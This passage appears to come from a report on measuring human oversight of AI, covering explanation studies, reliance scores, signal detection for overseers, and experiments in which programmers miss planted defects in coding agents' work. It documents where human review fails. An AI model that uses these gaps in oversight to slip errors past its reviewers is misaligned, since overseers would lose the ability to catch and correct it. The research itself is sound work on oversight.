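Prediction tasks also have this problem of directing people's attention. In the first meal experiment, people already knew the fat content and were asked about the AI, so they had good reason to study the explanation. In the second, they had to judge a plate of food and could accept the AI's recommendation without reading the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people avoid mental effort when they can, so how they use an explanation when instructed to is a poor guide to how they use it when reading it is optional.

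The same difference would apply to Marta. If a researcher asked her to predict the program's recommendation for an applicant, she would have to think about the program, but at her desk she has to decide whether the applicant qualifies. With ninety seconds for each file, she may never open the explanation that helped her do well in the researcher's test.

This account would also explain why the ratings reversed between the two tasks. In the prediction task, people found the ingredient list slightly more demanding than the similar plates and liked it less. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that in the decision task, people avoided the effort of checking the list and relied on the AI's recommendation. People may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent system.

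Some evidence supports this. When 11 people did the decision task while saying their thoughts aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking through each plate may have made them pay attention to explanations that others skipped. But the group was small and its members were mostly graduate students, so they may have had different tastes. The cognitive forcing experiment gives stronger support, because people caught more errors when the design gave them a reason to think. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that prediction tasks, which force people to think about the AI, probably make explanations look more useful than they are in practice. None of these experiments measured how long people looked at the explanations, so the role of attention is an inference.

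The apartment experiments suggest that people can also pay too much attention to a model. Those who worked through the formula seem to have overlooked the apartment itself. Another difference between the tasks is that predicting the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment takes only arithmetic, while recognising that the price is absurd takes some knowledge of apartments. A person could therefore calculate the model's price exactly and see nothing wrong with it.

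### Prediction as a cheap first filter

Researchers have practical reasons to keep using prediction tests. Buçinca and colleagues accept that experiments with realistic tasks are expensive and could slow the development of new explanations, and they call for cheaper tests that correctly forecast the results of realistic ones. A prediction test could serve as a first filter. If an explanation doesn't help people predict a system, a longer study of whether it improves their decisions may not be worth paying for.

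The savings depend on the task. In the meal study, payments came to about $400 for the 200 people recruited to predict and $565 for the 113 recruited to decide, so the prediction test saved little. It would save far more if the realistic decision task required doctors or experienced caseworkers. A researcher can also score predictions using only the system's outputs, but scoring decisions requires the right answers, which Marta's office may not have.

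Prediction scores are useful as a filter only if explanations rejected for low scores would also have failed the realistic test. In the meal study, the two explanations would have passed or failed together, and a researcher who kept both could have found the difference between them later. In the apartment study, a researcher who kept only the version with the best prediction scores would have chosen the short formula, whose users corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment least. Prediction scores are therefore safer for rejecting explanations that teach people nothing than for choosing the best of the rest. Even a minimum score could wrongly exclude a system that people find hard to predict but easy to correct.

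For some purposes, predicting a system is useful in itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their own model's formula, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed apartments to exploit that weakness. They had time to search for failures and did not also have to price apartments. An office could divide the work in the same way. One person who understands the program could work out that it mishandles irregular incomes, and the program could then show Marta and her colleagues a warning on files with such incomes.

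The red message in the fourth experiment suggests that such warnings can work, but it appeared only on apartments the researchers had designed to fool the model. A warning about irregular incomes would also appear on many files the program had handled correctly, and Marta might learn to ignore it.

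## Scoring when people accept and reject advice

Marta accepted eight of her program's ten wrong recommendations. Perhaps she had judged those applications correctly and its advice changed her mind, in which case her office could change how the program presents that advice. Or perhaps she would have made the same eight mistakes alone and needs training in the benefit rules. To tell which is true, a researcher has to know what Marta would have decided without the program.

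### Own answer, advice, final answer

Researchers usually use a two-step protocol, in which a person gives her own answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Psychologists first used this protocol to study how people take advice from each other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two scores based on the protocol, and many researchers now use them.

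Suppose two overseers each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and their results before seeing any advice are identical. The overseer and the AI are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 20, and only the overseer is right on 10. Each overseer alone would score 70 per cent, and the AI alone would score 80 per cent.

Overseer A accepts every answer the AI gives. Overseer B keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her. When only the AI is right, she switches to its answer in 14 of 20 cases, and when only she is right, she keeps her own in 6 of 10. Both overseers get 80 answers right.

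| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Overseer A | Overseer B | Schemmer and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | 60 | Not scored |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 | Not scored |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 0 | 6 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 4 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | 14 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0 | 6 | Under-reliance |
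| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | Not scored |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 | Not scored |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four outcomes in which the AI confirms the person's first answer. If B says yes, the AI says yes and B says yes again, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

### The same accuracy with different scores

Researchers calculate several scores from these outcomes, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for most of them. In the table, a disagreement is a case where the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

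| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final answers / all cases | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's / all cases | 100% | 88% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer / disagreements | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | right final answers after a disagreement / disagreements | 67% | 67% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to the AI's right answer / cases where only the AI was right at first | 1 | 0.7 |
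| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | own right answers kept / cases where only the person was right at first | 0 | 0.6 |

Neither measure of accuracy distinguishes A from B. Agreement and switching do, but they don't show whether B was right to switch less. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten decisions and a person who accepts seven of its answers. She gets all ten decisions right if she rejects the three wrong answers, but her accuracy is 40 per cent if she rejects three right ones.

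RAIR and RSR show where B's right answers come from. As long as she never abandons an answer the AI agrees with,

right answers = both right + RAIR × only the AI right + RSR × only the person right

which for B is 60 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.6 × 10, or 80.

B rejected only six of the AI's 20 errors, or 30 per cent, even though her RSR is 0.6. RSR leaves out the ten cases that she would also have got wrong on her own. The gap could be even larger for Marta, who rejected two of ten wrong recommendations. If those were the only two she would have judged correctly alone, her RSR is 2/2, a perfect score. If she would have judged all ten correctly, it is 2/10. An office that wants to know how many errors get through needs a plain count of them, and it needs RSR only to work out why they get through.

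For estimates such as house prices, researchers often use the weight of advice, which Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, describe as a measure of how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's. The formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first values an apartment at $1 million, sees the AI's estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million, the weight is 0.75. Like the switch fraction, this score doesn't show whether the person was right to change their estimate.

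#### Holding firm without telling good advice from bad

RAIR and RSR are only informative together. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement switches half the time when the AI is right and holds firm half the time when it is wrong, so her RAIR and RSR are both 0.5. If she switched at random 30 per cent of the time, her scores would be 0.3 and 0.7. If someone switches without regard to the quality of the advice, their two scores add up to about 1. Overseer A's add up to exactly 1, and B's to 1.3.

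This sum changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people, advised by an AI, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
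| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People in the group with an RSR of 72 per cent also kept their own answer about 70 per cent of the time when the AI was right. Their two scores add up to 1.01, so they kept their own answers almost regardless of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it is weak evidence of that.

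With highlighted words, the sum rises to 1.08. The researchers argue that people became better at telling good advice from bad, because RAIR rose (p = 0.05) without a significant fall in RSR. But RSR may still have fallen by an amount too small to detect, so a test of the sum would be more convincing. Trust ratings did not reflect the change in RAIR, though they are only weakly related to use anyway.

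Other explanations seem mainly to make people switch more. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, and a lower RSR than no explanation. Both differences are uncertain, with plausible ranges of 0.3 to 32.9 per cent for RAIR and 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for RSR. People who saw examples apparently accepted more advice, both good and bad.

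### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Researchers call reliance appropriate when people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but they disagree on how to measure it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments published between 2020 and 2025 and found three definitions in use.

Ten of the experiments used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final answer and ignores the first answer. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two used the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and co-workers proposed in 2023 to measure whether an AI's influence helps or harms people's decisions.

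The dominance view names all eight outcomes, including those where the person and the AI agree from the start. A shared right answer is "beneficial reliance" and a shared mistake is "detrimental reliance". Switching to the AI's right answer is "beneficial over-reliance", a confusing label because over-reliance is a mistake in the other two schemes. When both are wrong from the start in a two-step experiment, the person made the mistake before she saw the advice, so the AI can't have caused it. Counting shared mistakes still makes sense if the AI's agreement stops people from thinking again.

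These differences matter for comparing results across papers. Overseer B accepted 14 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so under the traditional view her over-reliance is 70 per cent. In four of those cases she gave up a right answer of her own. Schemmer and colleagues would divide those four by the ten cases where only she was right, which gives 40 per cent. Raees and Papangelis print a formula that divides the four by all 30 disagreements, which gives 13 per cent.

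Under the traditional view, appropriate reliance on yes-or-no questions is the same as accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from people accepting right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

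When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, almost anything that makes them accept more advice will raise their accuracy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, raise this objection to an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which the AI detected fake reviews with 87 per cent accuracy and people with 51 per cent. Lai and Tan called the share of advice people accepted "trust" and found that several kinds of information increased both trust and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same information also made people accept more wrong advice.

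#### Who takes part

Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used lay participants, mostly online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Half of the papers listed their participants or tasks as a limitation. Online workers may know little about the subject and have little at stake, so their scores are a weak guide to how trained caseworkers or doctors would behave.

Wrong advice can still mislead professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. This comparison doesn't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have misread without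 any suggestion. A first answer, recorded before they saw the suggestion, would show that.

### Signal detection and the threshold for rejecting

An overseer may reject few outputs because she can't tell which are wrong, or because she wants strong evidence before she overrules the system. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to human oversight, with wrong or unfair outputs as the signal to detect.

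The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The overseer rejects any output whose suspiciousness exceeds her response threshold.

A researcher calculates both from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right outputs she rejects. Overseer B rejected 6 of the AI's 20 wrong answers and 6 of its 80 right ones, so *H* is 0.3 and *F* is 0.075. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, where a rate of 0.5 becomes 0.

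*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = −0.52 − (−1.44) = 0.92

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) = −½ × (−0.52 − 1.44) = 0.98

A *d′* of 0 would mean that B rejected right and wrong outputs equally often. Her *d′* of 0.92 shows some ability to tell them apart, although the two kinds still overlap a great deal. The second number, *c*, describes her threshold. It is positive if she leans towards accepting outputs and negative if she leans towards rejecting them.

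#### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula, which in a slightly simplified form is

best threshold = (right outputs / wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

The result is a ratio, so a threshold of 4 means the overseer should reject an output only if her impression of it is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. With 80 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, the best threshold is 4 if missing an error and raising a false alarm are equally bad. If missing an error is four times as bad, the best threshold falls to 1.

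B's own threshold works out at about 2.5. The table shows what would happen if she kept the same sensitivity but changed her threshold.

| Threshold | Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | Right outputs rejected, of 80 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 81% |
| 2.5 (overseer B) | 6 | 6 | 80% |
| 1 | 14 | 26 | 68% |

B could gain a point of accuracy by catching half as many errors, so a manager who rewarded her for accuracy alone would be encouraging her to let errors through. In Marta's office, a missed error may leave a family without money, while a false alarm may take ten minutes of a colleague's time. The office might therefore prefer the bottom row, despite its low accuracy.

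#### How recommendations shift the threshold

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection to study how different kinds of AI assistance affect human judgement, with oversight in mind. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. A control group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

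The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the control group's. In the researchers' example of a forensic analyst who uses AI to identify suspects, a shift like this would lead to more false accusations, and measuring accuracy alone would not detect it.

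In the group without recommendations, *c* was only 0.09 lower than in the control group, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that this design preserves people's standards of evidence. Their evidence for preferring it to plain recommendations is weaker than it sounds, because *c* differs by only 0.10 between the two designs. The results show that advice can change how much evidence people require, but they don't show how many of the AI's errors people caught, because the signal was the theme, not an error by the AI.

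The task in *EduPanel* (2026) is closer to an overseer's job. Experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts gave low agreement scores to 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.1. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors.

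The experts could also revise their own ratings of the videos. They did so in 21 per cent of instances where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right. An expert who sees that the AI is wrong may have good reason to keep her own rating, so leaving it unchanged isn't necessarily a failure. But a researcher who looked only at revisions would have missed most of what the experts noticed. A researcher who relied only on what Marta said could make the opposite mistake, because she might say that a recommendation looks wrong and still sign it off.

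#### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. They looked at cases where a person's own judgement differed from the AI's. People accepted the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and resisted it 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. These rates are an RAIR of 0.34 and an RSR of 0.80 on Schemmer and colleagues' scores.

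These averages give a *d′* of about 0.43. For comparison, overseer B's sensitivity is 0.78 when calculated from her 30 disagreements alone. It was 0.92 over all 100 cases because that figure also counts the 60 cases that she and the AI both got right. Sensitivity can't be compared directly between studies that calculate it from different sets of cases.

Berger and colleagues compared this way of working with one in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person, who doesn't see the AI's answer, breaks any tie. Accuracy was higher with the tie-breaker in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The tie-breaker sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

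The researchers conclude that people who receive advice are bad at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to accept it. Judging by the averages, reluctance seems to explain most of the difference between the two methods. The tie-breakers' decisions give a *d′* of about 0.48, hardly better than 0.43, but they sided with the AI much more often, and the AI was right in most disagreements. The more accurate method therefore let through more of the AI's errors. It would suit an organisation that wants as many correct decisions as possible, but not one that mainly wants to stop the AI's mistakes.

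### From the test to the job

#### Few cases behind each score

RAIR and RSR use only some of the cases in a test. Overseer B answered 100 questions, but her RSR is based on only ten of them, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Schemmer and colleagues gave each person 16 reviews, with wrong advice on eight. Since people were right only about half the time on their own, a typical person's RSR was based on around four reviews. Someone who is never right when the AI is wrong has no RSR, because the formula would divide by zero.

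Different people's scores also come from different questions. An expert gets only the hardest questions wrong, so her RAIR measures how she responds to advice on those. A beginner's RAIR also includes easy questions, where good advice may be easier to recognize. The beginner could therefore score higher than the expert without being any better at judging advice.

Signal detection also has trouble with small numbers. Overseer A rejected nothing, so both of her rates are 0 and *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A's hit rate becomes 0.5/21 and her false-alarm rate 0.5/81, which gives a *d′* of 0.52. This value is above 0 only because there were fewer wrong outputs than right ones, so it isn't evidence that she can recognise errors. The paper also advises estimating sensitivity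 across several tasks, which reduces the effect of the correction.

#### The effect of answering first

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people asked for a first answer may anchor on it, and note that in many real decisions, people don't make a separate judgement before the AI is involved. People's reluctance to abandon an answer they have just given may partly explain the low acceptance of right advice in Berger and colleagues' data.

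Answering before seeing the recommendation may help an overseer, because it is a form of cognitive forcing, which helped people catch more errors in the meal experiment. If Marta did well in a two-step test but saw the program's recommendation first at work, the test would probably overestimate how many errors she catches there.

Her office could avoid this by hiding the recommendation on a random selection of files and showing it from the start on the rest. If caseworkers decided 70 per cent of cases correctly without advice but only 20 per cent when the program gave them wrong advice, and the two sets of cases were equally difficult, the office would know that the program was misleading them. It wouldn't know which decisions the program had changed.

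#### Errors that are too common

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than overseers meet at work, as do balanced prediction tests and experiments with planted defects in code. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right 86 per cent of the time, but they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

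Suppose overseer B always rejects 30 per cent of wrong outputs and 7.5 per cent of right ones. Her sensitivity and threshold never change, but her value to the office depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong.

| Wrong outputs per 100 | Errors B catches | Right outputs B overturns | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 4 | 50% | 61% |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 80% | 80% |
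| 10 | 3 | 7 | 90% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 7 | 99% | 92% |

In a test with as many wrong outputs as right ones, B raises accuracy by 11 points. When one output in ten is wrong, as in Marta's office, she lowers accuracy by four points. Keeping her would still be worthwhile if missing an error does more than about twice as much harm as overturning a right decision.

B's behaviour would probably not stay the same, either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who classify images of blood cells, describes the prevalence effect, in which people looking for something rare answer "no" more often and miss more of it. People who work with the same stream of cases tend to shift in the same direction, so combining their answers doesn't remove the effect. A second caseworker who checked Marta's files might therefore miss many of the same errors.

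A system's accuracy can also affect how people use it. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on a highly accurate AI and too little on a less accurate one. The mix of answers may matter too. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed colds, influenza and dengue fever with help from an AI. They were worse at matching their reliance to the quality of its advice when its training data included too many dengue cases.

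Marta's office could run a test with a realistic share of errors, but it would need many files. If the program is wrong on one file in ten and Marta would judge half of those correctly on her own, only five files in 100 would count towards her RSR. She would have to work through 200 files to reach even the ten cases behind overseer B's uncertain score, which would take five hours at ninety seconds per file.

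## Overseeing a coding agent: confidence, checking and defects caught

The scores for taking advice compare a person's first answer with her final one. They can't be used in the same way with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a whole task using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A programmer who asks an agent to write a function doesn't write her own version first, so there is no first answer to compare. She gets finished code, which she can accept, edit, test, send back or throw away. Some researchers therefore plant defects in an agent's work and record whether people find them, how they check and how confident they feel.

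### More to oversee than one answer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast checking a single output, such as a risk score, with overseeing an agent, whose plans, actions and intermediate results appear faster than a person can review them. Suppose Marta's program also fetched bank records, worked out each applicant's income and sent the decision letter. She could correctly agree with a decision and still miss a wrong payment date in the letter.

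People also oversee agents at several points in the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers set limits for their agents in advance, drafted plans with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. A test of oversight that covers only the final review does not count errors that a developer prevented with clear instructions. During review, several developers took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.

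Many agents ask permission before they run a command, and a log of approvals is a convenient but incomplete measure of oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless. But when 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one planted dangerous command, only 13.6 per cent refused. Anthropic published these figures to promote a feature that replaces most of the requests.

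Approval and interruption rates can also give conflicting indications of how closely people watch an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Neither rate shows whether users intervened at the right moments.

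### Three measures of the same work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what people felt, did and achieved on the same tasks. All 36 participants could write at least simple Python programs. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function to match a written specification. The researchers controlled the quality of the agent's first version so that, in each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect and one failed visibly.

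Participants had to get the code through a set of automatic checks before handing it over. Code with a silent defect passed these checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Code with a visible defect failed them, and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run their own examples, reopen the specification and question the agent.

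The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight. The last column shows the results for the 71 tasks with a silent defect and a usable outcome.

| Measure | What the researchers recorded | Result for silent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | Ratings from 1 to 5 of confidence in the solution and of how thoroughly the person had checked | Average confidence of 4.13 |
| Behavioural oversight | Actions such as running tests, rereading the specification and questioning the agent | At least one check beyond the required ones in 65 tasks |
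| Effective oversight | Whether the person found and fixed the defect | 28 defects resolved |

Participants handed over 43 of the 71 defects, so a manager who saw only the first two results would wrongly think that oversight was working well.

The measure of effective oversight is strict because it requires a repair. In four of the 43 failures, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. At work, that person could refuse to accept the code or ask a colleague for help, and either would count as a successful intervention.

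More skilled programmers resolved more of their silent defects, from 17 per cent for the six beginners to 39 per cent for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no clear relation to success, so an office can't assume that its most frequent users of agents are its best overseers.

### Confidence and thoroughness

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to resolve the defect. Across both rounds, confidence averaged about 4.25 for resolved defects and 4.05 for unresolved ones, a difference too small to help anyone decide which code to inspect again.

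Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same problem in a simpler task. They showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that the function's result must meet. The programmers rejected only 49 per cent of the incorrect assertions. This was better than guessing, since they rejected 26 per cent of the correct ones, but their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

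Explanations could raise that confidence without improving judgement. Average confidence was 4.25 when a comment described an assertion but left out one of its conditions, and 3.99 when there was no comment. Accuracy was 54 per cent with these incomplete comments and 63 per cent without any.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative in the coding experiment. They averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. Sixteen participants resolved only one of the two silent defects, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on that one. Ten gave the resolved defect the higher rating, four rated both the same and one gave it the lower rating. The paper does not account for the remaining participant.

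As with trust, comparing people with themselves gave a different result from comparing them with each other. Participants rated their checking as more thorough on tasks where they spent longer or ran the code more often than they usually did. But people who gave higher ratings overall did not spend significantly longer or run the code significantly more often than those who gave lower ratings. If one programmer usually rates her checking 5 and another usually rates his 3, their employer can't conclude that she checks more carefully. A drop from her usual 5 to a 3 would be a better reason to recheck her work.

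Even then, the rating may partly be a result of finding the defect. Participants gave it at the end of each task, when anyone who had fixed something knew that checking had been useful. Low ratings could also be common when the code is correct. If so, an office could not use them to tell which work contains a defect.

### From a generic check to a revealing test

One task, Billing, shows why so many checks failed to help. The function had to add up a gym member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The defective code also ignored refunds. The amounts below are invented.

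| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| €50 approved and €30 cancelled | €50 | €50 |
| €50 approved and €50 refunded | €0 | €50 |

Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its work, might not have revealed the problem. Testing a cancelled charge takes more thought, because it checks a specific requirement, but the defective code passes that test. Only the test with a refund gives a wrong total. The participant then has to realise that €50 is wrong, correct the code and run the test again. She could also have found the defect by reading the code.

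Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks.

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required ones | 6 |
| Generic checks only | 23 |
| A test of a specific requirement, but not one that could expose the defect | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the person misread | 5 |
| Defect recognised but not fixed | 4 |
| Defect fixed after a relevant check | 26 |
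| Defect fixed in another way | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never examined a specific requirement. When participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases, so most of the difficulty was in working out what to test. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, which the specification said to treat alike, then tried a mixed case and saw the code fail. A tool that listed the requirements the automatic checks didn't cover might help others do the same, though the researchers did not test one.

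Sorting these checks required some judgement. One researcher classified all the messages and test code, and a second independently classified about a quarter of them. They agreed 75 per cent of the time, so the boundary between generic and relevant checks is less exact than it appears in the table.

Success also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people resolved the Billing defect, but only one of 12 resolved the defect in the Conflicts task, where the function had to merge overlapping gym classes. The defective code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten o'clock and another starting at ten. Average confidence was still 4.08 for Conflicts, compared with 4.50 for Billing. The overall success rate of 39 per cent therefore applies to these six defects and isn't a general estimate of how many errors programmers catch.

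### Time, gaze and heart rate

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The 10.8 minutes include the repair, so the difference doesn't show how much longer they spent looking for the problem. Kaufman and Murali's programmers only had to judge the assertions, not fix them, and the difference was smaller. They averaged 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

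An office couldn't use this to set one minimum time for every review. Participants spent longer on Conflicts, where almost everyone failed, than on Billing, where most succeeded (8.7 against 6.1 minutes). Even when time distinguishes good from bad reviews of the same code, differences in difficulty can hide that relation when the reviews cover different code.

The amount of typing and cursor movement didn't distinguish success from failure either. People who resolved a defect went without typing for 62 per cent of the task, compared with 43 per cent for those who didn't. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, although they could have spent some of that time waiting for the agent. Software that treated a pause in typing as inattention might interrupt the most careful reviewers.

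Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements with smart glasses. Across all participants, people's eyes paused less often when they resolved a defect (147 times per minute against 167). But the 16 people who resolved one defect and not the other paused about seven more times per minute during the successful task. The first comparison may have reflected differences between people's usual eye movements, so a monitoring system based on it could flag people for how they normally read.

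Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not reliably distinguish correct code from defective code, or resolved defects from unresolved ones. Signs of physical arousal declined over the session, probably because people settled in. The measurements were averaged over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction when someone noticed a problem.

Other physical measures can detect mental effort that people don't report. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 students read code with and without help from an AI chatbot. Every three to five seconds, a small motor vibrated against the student's shoulder or arm, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more mental effort. Responses were 11.2 per cent slower with AI help, but the students' ratings of their own workload did not change.

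*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) used several sensors to compare programming with and without AI. Heart-rate variability and skin conductance did not differ between the two conditions. A brain-wave ratio and the blink rate each differed in only one of the two tasks. None of these signals measures oversight directly, since a programmer can work hard on a test that cannot expose the defect.

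### After a failure

Some of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said that an obvious AI mistake had prompted them to pay attention. The experiment gives some evidence of how long such an effect lasts. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between.

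The researchers call this suggestive evidence that people become more alert after a failure and then quickly relax. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.046), and all 11 tasks in the second group came from the same six people, who may have differed in skill from the others. If they had caught a second defect in those 11 tasks, a simple comparison of the counts would not have been significant (p of about 0.14). The two groups together caught 13 of 35 defects, or 37 per cent, but elsewhere the paper gives the success rate after a visible failure as 40 per cent, which would be 14 defects.

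The explanation also fits the numbers poorly. Participants resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure made people alert for a short time, their success should later have fallen back to about that level, or roughly four of 11 defects. Those six people resolved one of 11, and relaxing after a burst of attention doesn't explain why they did worse than people who had not yet seen a failure in that round.

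A larger change came after the first round, when participants learned which of their solutions had failed. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They made extra checks in about 92 per cent of tasks in both rounds, but the share of defects they recognised rose from 31 to 54 per cent. Counting checks would not have revealed this improvement, nor would measuring confidence, which barely changed (from 4.17 to 4.09).

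Practice may explain part of this gain. One participant also said the feedback had made them suspect a trap in the tasks. Programmers seldom get such prompt feedback at work or have such good reason to expect a hidden defect, so the second-round results may overestimate how well people would do on the job.

### Faster review of a web agent

People struggle to work out what to check, so a better display of the agent's work might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that browses the web to complete tasks. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

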